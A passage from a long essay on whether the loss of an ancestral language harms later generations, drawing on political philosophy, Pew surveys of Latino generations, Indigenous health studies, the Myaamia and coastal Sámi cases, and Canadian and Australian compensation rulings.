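Speed matters because slow change gives people time to carry parts of the old into the new. Hale thought that before large states existed, languages usually disappeared among small multilingual communities whose grammars had first begun to merge. In modern times, dominant languages overwhelm local ones. But slow change can still end a language. The Gaelic of East Sutherland faded over generations and was replaced by English, which is not a form of Gaelic.

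It is less clear how much it matters whether speakers direct the change. Nobody planned how English changed after Chaucer, while some parents deliberately stop passing on a language. So control doesn't settle whether a language has ended, though it may affect whether outsiders should object. Scheffler (2009) argues in *Immigration and the significance of culture* that immigration inevitably changes both the newcomers' culture and the host society's, and that trying to prevent this is a mistake. In his view, people legitimately preserve a culture by creatively extending what they inherit. By that standard, an Irish novel in English can carry on an Irish tradition, even though it doesn't help preserve the Irish language.

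Deliberate control can also mean resisting change. New Zealand's Māori language commission has had some success in replacing words that Māori borrowed from other languages. Davis notes that people often scorn such purism as unnatural, but he asks why speakers should be free to change their language unthinkingly but not on purpose. Keeping an endangered language alive is also usually a deliberate effort to resist what would otherwise happen.

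### What survival could require of later people

Cohen declined to say how much weight his reason for keeping things should have. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him as saying he cared more about which ingredients go into a cake than about their proportions. Harry objects that how to weigh one value against another is also a philosophical question. The weight is crucial for languages, because keeping one alive takes work from people who may not care about it.

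Charles Taylor gave cultural survival considerable weight. In his 1992 essay "The Politics of Recognition" he defended the aim of Quebec's language laws, which stopped French-speaking and immigrant families from sending their children to English-language schools. He saw that these laws were meant to ensure there would be French speakers in later generations, as well as to help people who already wanted to speak French. He thought a liberal society could pursue this goal if it protected fundamental rights such as free speech, which he distinguished from lesser freedoms such as choosing the language of a shop sign.

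The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied that people cannot conserve cultures as they conserve species, because a tradition continues only if people who grow up in it find it convincing enough to carry on. He thought that a state could make this possible but could not guarantee it, because a guarantee would take away people's freedom to reject the tradition, and without that freedom they can't really make it their own.

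This objection is strong against Krauss's comparison with the condor, but weaker against Quebec's schools. A child who goes to a French school can still learn English, move to Toronto and bring up children in English. Every school also has to teach in some language before its pupils are old enough to choose one. Someone who grew up speaking only English because their parents gave up Emilian had no choice either.

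The objection becomes stronger if survival is a right that imposes duties on speakers. Song reports that the legal philosopher Denise Réaume worries such a right could oblige people to stay in a group or even join it. Huw Lewis rejects a right to survival for much the same reason. Réaume and Leslie Green defend a more limited right to linguistic security, which lets people live a full life in their own language without serious obstacles. Green thinks people's interest in this security extends about as far as their great-grandchildren.

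Song argues that a language should ideally last indefinitely, because what people do in it is more meaningful if others will carry it on, just as a writer hopes for readers after her death. Song also points out that the wishes of the dead sometimes bind the living, as when doctors must respect a dead person's refusal to donate organs. But that refusal only requires doctors to leave a body alone. A duty to keep Emilian alive would require people to raise their children speaking it, and those children to do the same with theirs.

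Most of the duties Song derives are much lighter and fall on other people. Governments should not suppress the language, and nobody should press parents to stop passing it on. Song also wants private businesses in the area to use it, and accepts that competing interests could outweigh any of these duties. Réaume's and Lewis's worry has little force against these duties, because they leave speakers free to give up the language.

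The value of a language can also give people reason to record it while someone still speaks it. Davis thinks linguists should do this, and recording costs far less than sustaining a community of speakers. A great-grandchild who knows only English may be glad the recordings exist, and sorry that no one speaks the language any more, without having a duty to learn it.

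## What surveys, revivals and health studies show about descendants

An unfelt loss is hard to study because researchers have to question people who rarely think about it. Latinos in the United States are a good group to start with because their families arrived at very different times, which lets pollsters compare immigrants with people whose grandparents or great-grandparents immigrated.

Mora and Lopez (2023), in *Latinos’ Views of and Experiences With the Spanish Language*, report on a survey of 3,029 Latino adults that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out in August 2022. Both the ability to speak Spanish and the wish to see it continue were weaker in each later generation:

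| | Immigrants | Second generation | Third generation or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can hold a conversation in Spanish at least pretty well | 93% | 69% | 34% |
| Think it extremely important that future US Latinos speak Spanish | 42% | 31% | 13% |
| Think it at least somewhat important | 92% | 84% | 68% |
| Think it not too important or not important at all | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| Think a person must speak Spanish to be Latino | 29% | 15% | 7% |

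The fall from 42 to 13 percent is far too large to be due to chance. The margins of error in Pew Research Center's *2022 National Survey of Latinos* (2023) are 3.9 percentage points for immigrants and 6.6 for the third generation and later.

About two-thirds of the grandchildren can't hold a conversation in Spanish. Few seem to be grieving this, but about two-thirds think it is at least somewhat important that future Latinos can speak Spanish, and only 12 percent chose "not important at all".

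These answers don't measure regret directly, though, because Pew asked what people wanted for future generations, not whether they missed Spanish themselves. Close to 40 million Latinos in the United States speak Spanish at home, so parents might want their children to learn it because it is useful for work, a reason that doesn't apply to Emilian.

Pew also asked Latinos who speak little or no Spanish whether another Latino had ever made them feel bad about it, and 54 percent said yes. The figure was 55 percent in the third generation and later, so having more distant immigrant ancestors did not protect people. It was higher among those under 50 than among older people (57 against 44 percent), and higher among those who had been to college. Documented (2025), a New York news site that covers immigrants, describes young people who call themselves "No Sabo kids", a former insult that comes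 from a beginner's mistake for "I don't know" in Spanish. Kleyn told the site that some Latinos stop using Spanish because others shame or target them for speaking it. A family can therefore be shamed for speaking Spanish in one generation and for not speaking it in the next.

This shame harms descendants, but it comes from how other people treat them, and it depends on those people still speaking Spanish. Ubykh has no speakers left to tease a great-grandchild for not knowing it. As a language disappears, so does this source of unhappiness, though losing the language may have harmed descendants in other ways.

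Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them*, based on an October 2025 survey of 4,923 Latinos, reports that being Latino was extremely or very important to 71 percent of immigrants, 57 percent of the second generation and 51 percent of the third or later. The analysis doesn't cover what people want for the future of Spanish, but comparing it with the 2022 survey suggests that people's sense of being Latino outlasts their Spanish. In 2022, only a third of the third or later generation could converse in the language.

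### People who drop out of the surveys

All these figures come from people who call themselves Hispanic or Latino, terms that Pew uses interchangeably. They leave out descendants who no longer identify that way, who are probably the ones who care least. The economists Brian Duncan and Stephen Trejo call this change in identification ethnic attrition.

Descendants of Hispanic immigrants are less likely to call themselves Hispanic with each generation. According to Pew Research Center's *Hispanic Identity Fades Across Generations as Immigrant Connections Fall Away* (2017), 97 percent of immigrants from Latin America or Spain call themselves Hispanic, as do 92 percent of the second generation and 77 percent of the third. The share falls to half in the fourth generation and later, which includes the immigrants' great-grandchildren.

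A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. In the 2022 survey, 32 percent of the third generation and later thought it extremely or very important that future Latinos speak Spanish. Suppose this figure holds for both grandchildren and great-grandchildren who identify as Latino, and that no one who has stopped identifying agrees:

Grandchildren: 0.32 × 77 = about 25 in every 100

Great-grandchildren: 0.32 × 50 = 16 in every 100

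The true figures are probably higher, because some people who have left the group still care about the language. In 2015 and 2016 Pew surveyed 401 adults who said they had Hispanic ancestors but did not consider themselves Hispanic. Sixty-four percent of them thought it important for future Hispanics in the United States to speak Spanish, compared with 88 percent of those who identified as Hispanic.

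In other respects, these 401 people come close to an example of unfelt loss. Ninety percent were more proficient in English than in Spanish, and 81 percent had never thought of themselves as Hispanic. Asked whether their background had been an advantage or a disadvantage, 86 percent said it had made no difference to their lives. When Pew asked why they didn't consider themselves Hispanic, the most common answer, from 27 percent, was that their ancestry was mixed or too far back. Their support for Spanish looks more like goodwill towards other people's children than a wish to speak it themselves. Even this survey included only people who knew they had Hispanic ancestors and told a pollster about them.

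Duncan and Trejo (2016), in *The Complexity of Immigrant Generations*, measured attrition using birthplaces instead of what people said about their ancestry. Their data came from a large US government survey from 2003 to 2013 that recorded where respondents and their parents were born, which also gave the grandparents' birthplaces for children living with both parents. They measured how many immigrants from five Hispanic and five Asian origins, and how many of their descendants, identified as Hispanic or Asian. Among people with Hispanic origins, the share fell from 99 percent of immigrants to 93 percent of their adult children and 82 percent of their grandchildren. Among people with Asian origins, it fell from 96 to 79 and then to 58 percent.

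Most of the loss happened in mixed families. Almost all grandchildren with Hispanic ethnicity on both sides of the family identified as Hispanic (98 percent), but only 65 percent of those with it on one side did. Duncan and Trejo (2024), in *Immigrant Age at Arrival and the Intergenerational Transmission of Ethnic Identification*, found the same thing when they compared the children of Mexicans who had immigrated before the age of nine with the children of those who had come at nine to fourteen. The first group were more likely not to identify as Hispanic, 3.3 percent against 2.2. Marriage to non-Hispanics and to people born in the United States accounted for 86 percent of the part of this gap that the researchers could explain, and the parents' command of English for 19 percent. (The shares add up to more than 100 because where the families lived worked in the opposite direction.)

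Intermarriage gives less reason to expect a descendant to miss any one ancestral language. A woman with one Mexican great-grandparent and seven from other places may have lost three or four ancestral languages. It would be surprising if she missed Spanish in particular, and even more surprising if she grieved for all of them.

Attrition also distorts comparisons of how well descendants are doing. Grandchildren of Hispanic immigrants who no longer identify as Hispanic have parents with, on average, over 0.8 more years of schooling than the parents of those who still do. In earlier work on Mexican Americans aged 16 and 17, Duncan and Trejo found that the high school dropout rate was 25 percent higher when they counted only those who identified as Mexican. A researcher who studied only self-identified Hispanics might conclude that assimilation had done little for the third generation, because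 the sample would leave out the people it had helped most. For Asians the bias goes the other way, because those who stop identifying as Asian have less educated parents than those who still do.

### Grandchildren who want to remember

The best-known claim that descendants miss what they lost comes from the American historian Marcus Lee Hansen. In a 1937 address to the Augustana Historical Society, a group interested in the history of Swedish Lutherans in America, he called it an almost universal phenomenon that "what the son wishes to forget the grandson wishes to remember" (reissued by *Kultur Classics*). EBSCO's *Hansen effect* explains that the sons distanced themselves from the old language and customs to become American, while the grandsons were secure enough to want them back.

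Hansen had little evidence for his claim. *Marcus Hansen as Historian* points out that the published histories of immigrant groups were still superficial when he died in 1938, and that he was unaware of relevant research by demographers and sociologists. His audience was also a poor test of it, because people who join a society for the history of their own ethnic group want to remember. Nahirny and Fishman, who described grandsons with no strong feelings either way, thought the claim was wrong.

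By the 1970s, however, many Americans were talking about an ethnic revival among the descendants of European immigrants. The sociologist Herbert Gans (1979), in *Symbolic ethnicity*, argued that assimilation was continuing and that there had been no revival. He thought people had noticed a new way of being ethnic that took little effort. Members of the third and fourth generations wanted to feel Italian or Polish from time to time, and they could do this with a festival, a dish or a holiday in the old country, without learning a language, joining an organisation or changing their daily lives.

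Gans's explanation fits the survey answers from Latinos better than Hansen's does. Many say Spanish is important, few say it is extremely important, and the share who speak it keeps falling. In a later paper, Gans suggested that European ethnicity is disappearing among the descendants of immigrants who came between about 1870 and 1924, though traces will probably remain. He presented this as a hypothesis because researchers had done little work on the fourth, fifth and later generations. There is therefore very little direct evidence about the generations one would most expect not to feel the loss.

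A symbolic attachment can still involve real feeling. In *The Third Generation Problem*, Laube describes a woman who knew only four words of her family's lost language and apologised for knowing so few. She had not given the language up herself, yet she evidently thought she ought to know more of it. It's hard to know how many people feel as she does, since people who know a few words and never think about them are unlikely to mention them to an essayist.

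### Daily thoughts of loss

Native Americans report far more distress about lost languages than the descendants of European immigrants seem to. The sociologist Les Whitbeck and colleagues developed the Historical Loss Scale, on which respondents report how often they think about each of twelve losses, from never to several times a day. The list includes the loss of land, language and traditional spiritual ways. According to *Historical Loss Scale*, a description of the instrument, the researchers chose losses that people had raised in discussions, and elders then approved the list. Nearly everyone in those discussions brought up land, language and culture.

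In 2004 Whitbeck and colleagues published survey results from 143 Native American parents of children aged about ten to twelve. Thirty-six percent thought about the loss of their language at least once a day, and 34 percent thought about the loss of their culture that often. Most of these parents were too young to have lived through the worst of the events the survey's questions were based on.

The researchers later gave the scale to 459 children aged 11 to 13 and to their mothers or female caretakers. *Measuring the Burden of Historical Trauma*, from IREACH, a health research institute at Washington State University, reports that about a fifth of the children thought about historical losses every day, roughly as often as adults did. Some thought about them more often than their own parents, which surprised the researchers. But more children than adults said they never had such thoughts.

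Many of the children were not much less troubled than their parents, although they grew up with even less of what was lost. A shifting baseline would predict a much larger drop. These families live in communities where people still talk about the losses and see the effects of losing land every day. The great-grandchildren of Italian immigrants rarely hear such losses discussed at home. Whether later generations feel a loss may therefore depend less on how long ago it happened than on whether anyone keeps telling them about it.

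The scale has two weaknesses as evidence of harm. It reminds respondents of each loss before asking how often they think of it, which may make such thoughts seem more frequent than they are. It might also be measuring depression, since unhappy people dwell on unhappy things. Whitbeck and colleagues tested this with the children's answers and found that thoughts of loss and symptoms of depression were related but distinct. Children who thought more about the losses had more symptoms, even after the researchers allowed for family circumstances, discrimination and recent bad events. But they measured both at about the same time, so either could have led to the other.

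### Myaamia, a language revived from documents

The Miami people, who call themselves and their language Myaamia, once lived mainly in what is now Indiana and Ohio. In 1846 the US government moved many of them west to Kansas, and later to what became Oklahoma. Families gradually shifted to English. By the 1960s no fluent speakers were left, and linguists listed the language as extinct.

But it had left a large written record. French Jesuit missionaries had compiled dictionaries of it around 1700, and linguists had written down speakers' stories and vocabulary as late as the early twentieth century. In the late 1980s David Costa, a graduate student at Berkeley, began working out the grammar from these papers. The missionaries had recorded thousands of words but often did not mark differences that matter in the language, such as whether a vowel was long or short. Costa recovered many of these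 by comparing the early records with later ones and with related languages that people still spoke.

Daryl Baldwin grew up in Ohio knowing that he was Miami but not speaking the language. As an adult he came across Myaamia word lists among family papers. He took a degree in linguistics and worked with Costa's material, and he and his wife Karen began using Myaamia at home with their children. In 2001 the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma and Miami University in Ohio set up a research programme directed by Baldwin. It now produces dictionaries and teaching materials, and the tribe runs summer programmes where children use the language.

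Wesley Leonard, a linguist and citizen of the Miami Tribe, argued that outsiders were wrong to call Myaamia extinct, because it still had documents and a people who could claim it. He also warned against judging reclamation by whether it produces fluent speakers. A family that uses Myaamia for greetings, prayers and meals has reclaimed part of the language, even if it speaks mostly English.

Myaamia is good evidence that descendants can come to value a language that no one in their family has spoken for decades. The Baldwins put years of work into it, which is a much stronger sign of interest than a survey answer. Participants also seem to benefit. Graduation rates among the tribe's students at Miami University rose sharply after the university introduced courses on Myaamia language and culture.

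It is less clear that the language caused the improvement. The courses also gave these students a group of friends, a dedicated member of staff and a reason to stay. A course in Miami history taught entirely in English might have had much of the same benefit. The evidence also comes from people who chose to take part. The tribe has several thousand citizens across the country, and many know at most a few words of the language, for reasons that could range from lack of time to lack of interest.

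### The coastal Sámi

Unlike Baldwin, who always knew he was Miami, some coastal Sámi did not know they were Sámi. The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and many lived by fishing and small-scale farming along the fjords of northern Norway, not by the reindeer herding that outsiders usually associate with them. Under a state policy of assimilation, many came to see their language as shameful. When the Norwegian anthropologist Harald Eidheim did fieldwork in a fjord community around 1960, he found that people spoke Sámi among themselves but took care to seem Norwegian in front of outsiders. Parents increasingly spoke only Norwegian to their children, and some never told them the family was Sámi. In parts of the coast where many people had called themselves Sámi in the 1930 census, hardly anyone did so in 1950.

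A child in such a family was the clearest case of unfelt loss, because someone who believes they are Norwegian cannot miss being Sámi. The grandparents might switch to another language when they wanted privacy, and the child might take it for Finnish or never ask what it was.

From the 1980s on, many of these people learned of their Sámi background from a relative, a parish register or a neighbour's remark. In 1991 young people in the coastal municipality of Kåfjord started a festival called Riddu Riđđu to celebrate the background their parents had hidden. It is now a large international event for Indigenous music and culture. Some neighbours were hostile, and people shot at the road signs the municipality put up in Sámi and Norwegian. In Nesseby, farther east, Jane Juuso developed courses for adults who had understood Sámi since childhood but could not bring themselves to speak it. She borrowed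 methods from cognitive therapy because fear and embarrassment held them back more than a lack of words did.

The electoral roll of Norway's Sámi parliament gives a rough idea of the scale of this change nationally. An adult can register if they consider themselves Sámi and at least one parent, grandparent or great-grandparent spoke Sámi at home. The roll grew from about 5,500 people in 1989 to more than 20,000 in 2021. It is an imperfect measure of regret over a lost language, because people also register for political reasons and most who qualify may never register.

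The Norwegian case also suggests that ethnic attrition can reflect distress as well as indifference. A Latino who stops identifying after two mixed marriages in the family may simply not care, while a fisherman who told the census he was Norwegian in 1950 may have cared so much that he could not talk about it. A survey of people who identify with the group would miss both. It would make descendants of Latinos look more attached than they are, and might completely overlook the distress of people like the fisherman.

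The sorrow that some coastal Sámi felt on learning about their families may have revealed a loss they had suffered all along, which is how Nagel saw the discovery of a betrayal. Or the discovery may have given them a new wish, to be Sámi and speak the language, and they were not badly off until they had it. Part of the sorrow clearly concerned things they had already missed, such as conversations with grandparents who had since died. They had also learned that their parents had kept a secret from them, which would hurt anyone. But some people presumably learn of a Sámi great-grandmother, find it interesting and go on as before. These people don't take part in revivals, so evidence from revivals, like surveys of people who still identify with the culture, gives too much weight to those who care.

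### Language and suicide in British Columbia

Health studies can avoid this problem, because a loss could damage people's health even if they never mentioned it. The most famous evidence comes from First Nations communities in British Columbia, which the Canadian government calls bands.

Suicide among First Nations youth in British Columbia was very high overall, but according to Health Research BC's *Aboriginal youth suicide and cultural continuity*, 90 percent of the deaths occurred in fewer than 10 percent of the bands, and a quarter of the bands had almost none. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde proposed an explanation in their original study, *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada’s First Nations*. They argued that young people need to feel that they will still be the same people in the future, because otherwise they have little reason to take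 care of their future selves. Radical change in a culture can weaken this feeling and the protection it gives against suicide.

In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde looked at steps that bands had taken to preserve their cultural past and secure future control of their civic lives. They used six markers, such as progress towards self-government, a land claim, and local control of schools or health services. Bands with none of these had a youth suicide rate of about 138 per 100,000 a year, while bands with all six had no youth suicides in the period studied.

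Language was not one of the six. Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde added it in 2007, in *Aboriginal language knowledge and youth suicide*. For about 150 bands, they took the share of members who told the census they could hold a conversation in an Aboriginal language, and compared bands where at least half could do so with the rest:

| Share of members who could converse in an Aboriginal language | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year |
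|---|---|
| At least half | 13.00 |
| Less than half | 96.59 |

Language also helped predict suicide after the researchers accounted for the other six markers. Advocates often cite the sevenfold difference. IC Magazine's *Preserving Language Key to Overcoming Native Suicide Epidemic* presents language as a protective measure, but the study can't show that language protects against suicide.

One problem is that the low rate comes from a small population, since only a few bands had a majority of speakers and most bands are small. If 1,300 young people live in those few bands and researchers follow them for six years, a single death gives a rate of about 13 per 100,000 a year, and a second death would double it. The bands with a smaller share of speakers contained many more people, so their high rate is more reliable than the low one.

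The study also compared communities rather than individuals. In a band where 60 percent of members speak the language, most speakers may be over fifty and most teenagers may speak only English. The study therefore can't show whether the language protects young people who speak it, young people who only grow up around it, or neither.

Another problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both language and suicide. A remote band may have kept its language because few outsiders settled nearby, and it may have fewer suicides perhaps because this isolation also let it keep its land and hunting grounds. A band that lost many children to distant boarding schools may have lost its language and suffered lasting damage to its families. In both cases language and suicide would be linked even if knowing the language had no effect on suicide. Controlling for the six markers accounts only for the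 factors they measure.

The cause could also run in the opposite direction, with suicide and the despair around it helping to end a language. Adults pass a language to children through thousands of ordinary conversations, and fewer of these take place in a community with many early deaths, heavy drinking and children in care. A single comparison between bands cannot show which changed first, but researchers could test this by measuring suicide and language use repeatedly over decades.

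### Other health studies and reviews

Diabetes follows a similar pattern. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (Oster et al., 2014) compared 31 First Nations, where diabetes rates ranged from 1.2 to 18.3 percent. Communities where more people knew the language had less diabetes, even after the researchers allowed for social and economic conditions. Because knowing a language is unlikely to lower blood sugar directly, the researchers treated it as a sign of broader cultural continuity. Communities that keep their language may also keep more of their traditional food and physical work, which are more likely causes of the lower rates.

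In a review titled *Health effects of Indigenous language use and revitalization*, Whalen and colleagues (2022) concluded that using and revitalizing Indigenous languages had mostly positive effects on health. Harding and colleagues (2025), in *Language improves health and wellbeing in Indigenous communities*, reviewed 262 academic and community studies from Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 78 percent linked the vitality of an Indigenous language to better health.

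The 78 percent is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is. A small set of interviews with enthusiastic learners counts as much as a survey of thousands, and researchers who find no link may be less likely to publish. Agreement among many studies is also weaker evidence when they share a weakness. If communities that keep their language usually keep their land too, a hundred comparisons will show the same link whether language or land is responsible.

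Selection also affects this research. Antman, Duncan and Trejo (2016), in *Ethnic Attrition and the Observed Health of Later-Generation Mexican Americans*, found that people of Mexican descent who no longer identify as Mexican tend to have health closer to that of non-Hispanic whites. Studies that rely on self-reported ethnicity therefore misrepresent how health changes as families assimilate. If the same happens in Indigenous communities, studies that include only people who stayed in the community and kept the identity may be comparing speakers with an unrepresentative group of non-speakers.

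Even so, the health research gives some reason to think that supporting a language can help people in communities still strongly connected to it. Language programmes bring older and younger people together and give a community something of its own to run. These benefits would be worthwhile even if learning the language had no separate effect.

### Looking for harm that no one reports

The First Nations studies provide little evidence about descendants who have left such communities, or whose whole community has adopted another language and is doing well. A better test would compare people who differ in language but in as little else as possible. Siblings are promising, since older children in immigrant families often speak the heritage language better than younger ones, who hear more of the new language at home. If the younger ones were lonelier, less close to their relatives or less satisfied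 with their lives, that would be evidence of a harm they might never have noticed. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of language from the effects of birth order.

A study like this could find harm to the generation whose parents stopped speaking the language, but it would be much less useful for studying great-grandchildren. By then, siblings and cousins all speak only the new language. Researchers could compare them with the great-grandchildren of families who kept the old language, but those families probably differed in other ways from the start, such as where they lived, how religious they were or how many married outsiders.

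Many of the things descendants might miss out on would not show up in a health study. Someone who reads her great-grandmother's letters in translation and misses the jokes is unlikely to be ill or depressed because of it. To find out whether she has lost something good, researchers would have to compare her life with the one she might have led. Surveys and medical records describe only the life she has, and for most great-grandchildren who live in comfort, they give no sign that anything is wrong with it.

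## Whether it matters that the loss was forced

A great-grandchild may be living well in English because a teacher once beat an ancestor for speaking the family's old language. Many people would say that this loss was a wrong, whatever the great-grandchild feels about it, but that no one is wronged when a family gives up its language freely. Davis doubts several of the usual reasons for preserving languages, but he doesn't see how any enlightened person could withhold support from people resisting violent suppression of theirs.

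Blake (2003) gives a philosophical version of this view in *Language Death and Liberal Politics*. According to Roche's (2019) summary in *Linguistic Injustice, Decolonization, and Language Endangerment*, Blake thinks the loss of a language is unjust only if it happens under discrimination, domination, humiliation or a similar social evil. Without such pressure, the loss may be tragic, but it isn't unjust. Where the pressure exists, losing the language also lowers the group's standing further.

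On this view, people should object to the injustice that causes the loss, not to the loss itself. Such an injustice can happen even when the language survives, as Welsh did. In the nineteenth century, some schools in Wales made a child caught speaking Welsh wear a wooden token called the Welsh Not, and a teacher might cane whoever had it at the end of the day. The view also seems to imply that a government has no duty of justice to keep a language going among people who have fair opportunities and prefer to speak something else.

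### When a choice is free

Applying Blake's view requires telling free choices from forced ones. Roche suggests using the standard of free, prior and informed consent from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. For language, this means that no one pushes people to change or penalises them for not changing, that they decide before the change is under way, and that they know what is likely to follow.

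Roche's best example comes from nineteenth-century Finland, where many Swedish-speaking families took up Finnish out of solidarity with the Finnish national movement. The 13 families he discusses made the change knowingly and on their own initiative, though they could have kept using Swedish at home, in public and at school without penalty.

Roche thinks that very few of today's language shifts come close to this. He draws on the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who distinguishes injustice in how a society distributes wealth from injustice in how much it respects different groups. Both poverty and contempt can pressure people into giving up their language. No one has to intend this coercion, and the people under it may not feel it.

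Malik, writing on Pandaemonium, describes speakers like these as people who want a better life, while Roche describes them as people with too few opportunities in their own language. Both can be true of the same family. A father who speaks only Spanish to his son because employers laughed at his own accent wants a better life for the boy, but he is also giving in to other people's contempt.

Roche's definition of coercion is very broad, though. If any large inequality makes a choice coerced, then both Ladefoged's Dahalo father, who was proud of his Swahili-speaking sons, and the Welsh child with the token were coerced. Most people want a word that separates these two cases. It seems better to say that the father made a choice in circumstances that may well have been unjust. He could then complain about the circumstances, and nobody would have to deny that his pride was genuine.

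Even the Finnish families were deciding for children who would grow up with the result and had no say in it, so David Crystal's remark about descendants applies to them too. Parents can give free, prior and informed consent for themselves, but they can't ask a child who isn't born yet.

Parents make many decisions like this, such as where to live and whether to bring up a child in a religion, and few people think they need the child's permission. But some decisions about language are much harder to reverse than others. Someone who grows up with two languages can drop one at twenty, but someone who grows up with one would need years of study to learn the other, and may never learn it well once the last fluent speakers have died. Crystal's point is therefore a good reason for bilingual parents to pass on both languages. It is a weaker reason for a great-grandchild to complain, since the same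 person would probably not exist if the family had chosen differently.

### Harm that no one intended

Song describes a form of injustice that can occur without anyone behaving badly. For contrast, Song begins with a case in which people were to blame. Phanna Xieng, a Cambodian American, had been doing the work of a more senior post at a bank in Washington State for several years. His superiors repeatedly refused to promote him, telling him it was because he could not speak "American". He became severely depressed, and in 1993 the state's supreme court found that the bank had discriminated against him.

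Suppose some Arabic speakers walk into a room in Flanders, talking loudly, and a Dutch speaker smirks and tells a friend that Arabic sounds interesting. The Arabic speakers don't hear the remark. It harms no one, and Song thinks free speech should protect it. But thousands of people make remarks like this, and together these remarks help keep Arabic at a low status.

Song calls the result structural linguistic injustice, adapting an idea from the American political theorist Iris Marion Young. Ordinary people do things that seem harmless, but together their actions rank some groups' languages above others. The lower-ranked groups face a threat of serious harm that the others do not. Song counts the Korean plantation workers in Hawaii as an example, because parents and children both had sensible reasons for favouring English. English-speaking families there never had to choose between languages.

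The parents ended up isolated, while their children faced what Song calls linguistic alienation. This happens when people's position in society cuts them off from a close relationship with the language they grew up with or came from. Song's main examples come from writers who lived under colonial rule. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o spoke Gikuyu at home and in the fields, until he went to a colonial school where English was the way to get ahead. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, described a Martinican who arrives in France and shuts himself in his room, reading aloud for hours to get his r's right. French people looked down on Martinicans who spoke Creole and treated those who spoke French as imitators, even though French was also their native language.

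The descendants of the Koreans in Hawaii were in a similar position. Song quotes Myung-sup Byun's report that even the third generation, whose mother tongue was English, had begun to realise they could not completely assimilate into American society as European immigrants had.

This kind of harm can affect people who never think about the lost language, but it depends on how others treat them now. A Londoner whose neighbours don't know that her great-grandmother was Italian is unlikely to experience it. Song's account also concerns abrupt shifts. In the gradual shift that Patten imagined, attitudes may add up in the same way, but the serious harm that would make the result unjust is harder to find.

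Song concentrates on remedies because there may be no one to blame. Making Arabic an official language in part of Belgium might not achieve much if people still treated it as out of place, so Song thinks individuals are also responsible for finding out what their everyday behaviour contributes to. That is a lot to ask of someone who makes one remark to a friend, but more reasonable to ask of teachers who advise parents about which language to speak at home.

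### The Canadian day scholars

Courts need someone to hold responsible, so they are better suited to cases in which a government set out to end a language. From 1920, Canadian law required every "Indian child" aged seven to fifteen to attend a residential school or another federal school. The last residential school closed in 1997. In an affidavit, the historian John Milloy said the schools' purpose was to eradicate the children's language, spirituality and cultural practices.

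In 2006 the government agreed to pay everyone who had lived at these schools. The agreement left out day scholars, who went to the same schools but slept at home, unless they had suffered sexual or serious physical abuse. Two chiefs in British Columbia, Shane Gottfriedson and Garry Feschuk, brought a class action for the day scholars in 2012. Other settlements dealt with abuse, so their case was about lost language and culture.

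The Federal Court of Canada's *Day Scholars Survivor and Descendant Class Settlement* (2021), a notice to the people affected, explains who belonged to each of the three classes. The court approved a settlement for survivors and descendants in *Gottfriedson v Canada* (2021) and one for the bands in *Gottfriedson v Canada* (2023):

| Class | Who belonged to it | What it received (Canadian dollars) |
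|---|---|---|
| Survivors | Aboriginal people who attended a residential school as day students between 1920 and 1997 | $10,000 each, and a $50 million fund shared with descendants |
| Descendants | Survivors' children, including adopted children | No payment in their own right, only the shared fund |
| Bands | First Nations that had a residential school on or near their land, or day scholars among their members, and that joined the case (325 by 2023) | $2.8 billion, held in trust |

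The shared fund supports language, culture, healing and education. The heirs of a survivor who died after May 30, 2005 could claim the $10,000, but only as part of the estate.

The descendant class was limited to survivors' children, so grandchildren and great-grandchildren had no claim of their own. At the hearing, descendants described the pain and dysfunction their parents and grandparents had suffered, and the family relationships and cultural identity they themselves had lost as a result. They felt these losses keenly. The testimony did not cover losses that descendants had never noticed, and it is hard to see how it could have.

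Class members objected to the settlement in 24 of the 45 written statements they sent in. Their common complaint was that $10,000 was not enough, although almost everyone who spoke at the hearing acknowledged that no one could put a price on what they had lost.

Most of the money went to the bands, for harm to whole communities. Each band receives $200,000 for planning, a share of $325 million to start work, and then a share of the fund's investment income each year. After 20 years the bands divide what remains. The money is for reviving languages and cultures, protecting heritage and improving wellness. Nine Indigenous directors run the trust, eight of them chosen by the bands.

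This arrangement fits Herstein's idea that a group's loss can outlast the people alive at the time. A band can claim for the whole period from 1920 even if nearly all its members were born later.

However, no court found Canada legally liable. The judge dismissed the survivors' and descendants' claims by consent, without deciding their merits. To win at trial, the bands would have had to prove a uniform intent to extinguish Indigenous languages and cultures over 77 years, under 23 governments and at 139 schools. The government also said that the $2.8 billion was not meant to put a value on the losses. The sums came from bargaining, so they are poor evidence of how large the losses were.

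### Putting a price on cultural loss in Australia

Australian judges have tried to put a monetary value on cultural loss. Under the Native Title Act 1993, Aboriginal groups can claim compensation when a government impairs land rights they hold under their traditional laws. The High Court first settled how to calculate this compensation in *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019), known as the Timber Creek case. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Northern Territory government had granted land and built public works around the town of Timber Creek, where the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples held native title.

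Gilbert + Tobin's *Native title compensation in a mining context* (2026) explains that native title compensation has two parts. Economic loss is tied to the land's freehold value, roughly what an ordinary owner could sell it for. Cultural loss covers a people's traditional attachment to the land, including the spiritual sustenance they get from it. At Timber Creek, the High Court set economic loss at half the freehold value, about A$320,000 before interest, and upheld an award of A$1.3 million for cultural loss.

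A spiritual connection has no market price, so the judges asked what sum the Australian community would regard as fair. They considered, for example, people's distress about water tanks on the path of a Dingo Dreaming, a route that an ancestral being took across the country. They also compared the government's acts to holes punched in a painting, since no one would judge the damage to a painting by the size of the holes. The loss belonged to the group, and the award went to the group as a whole. It covered the hurt people had already felt over about three decades and the hurt still to come.

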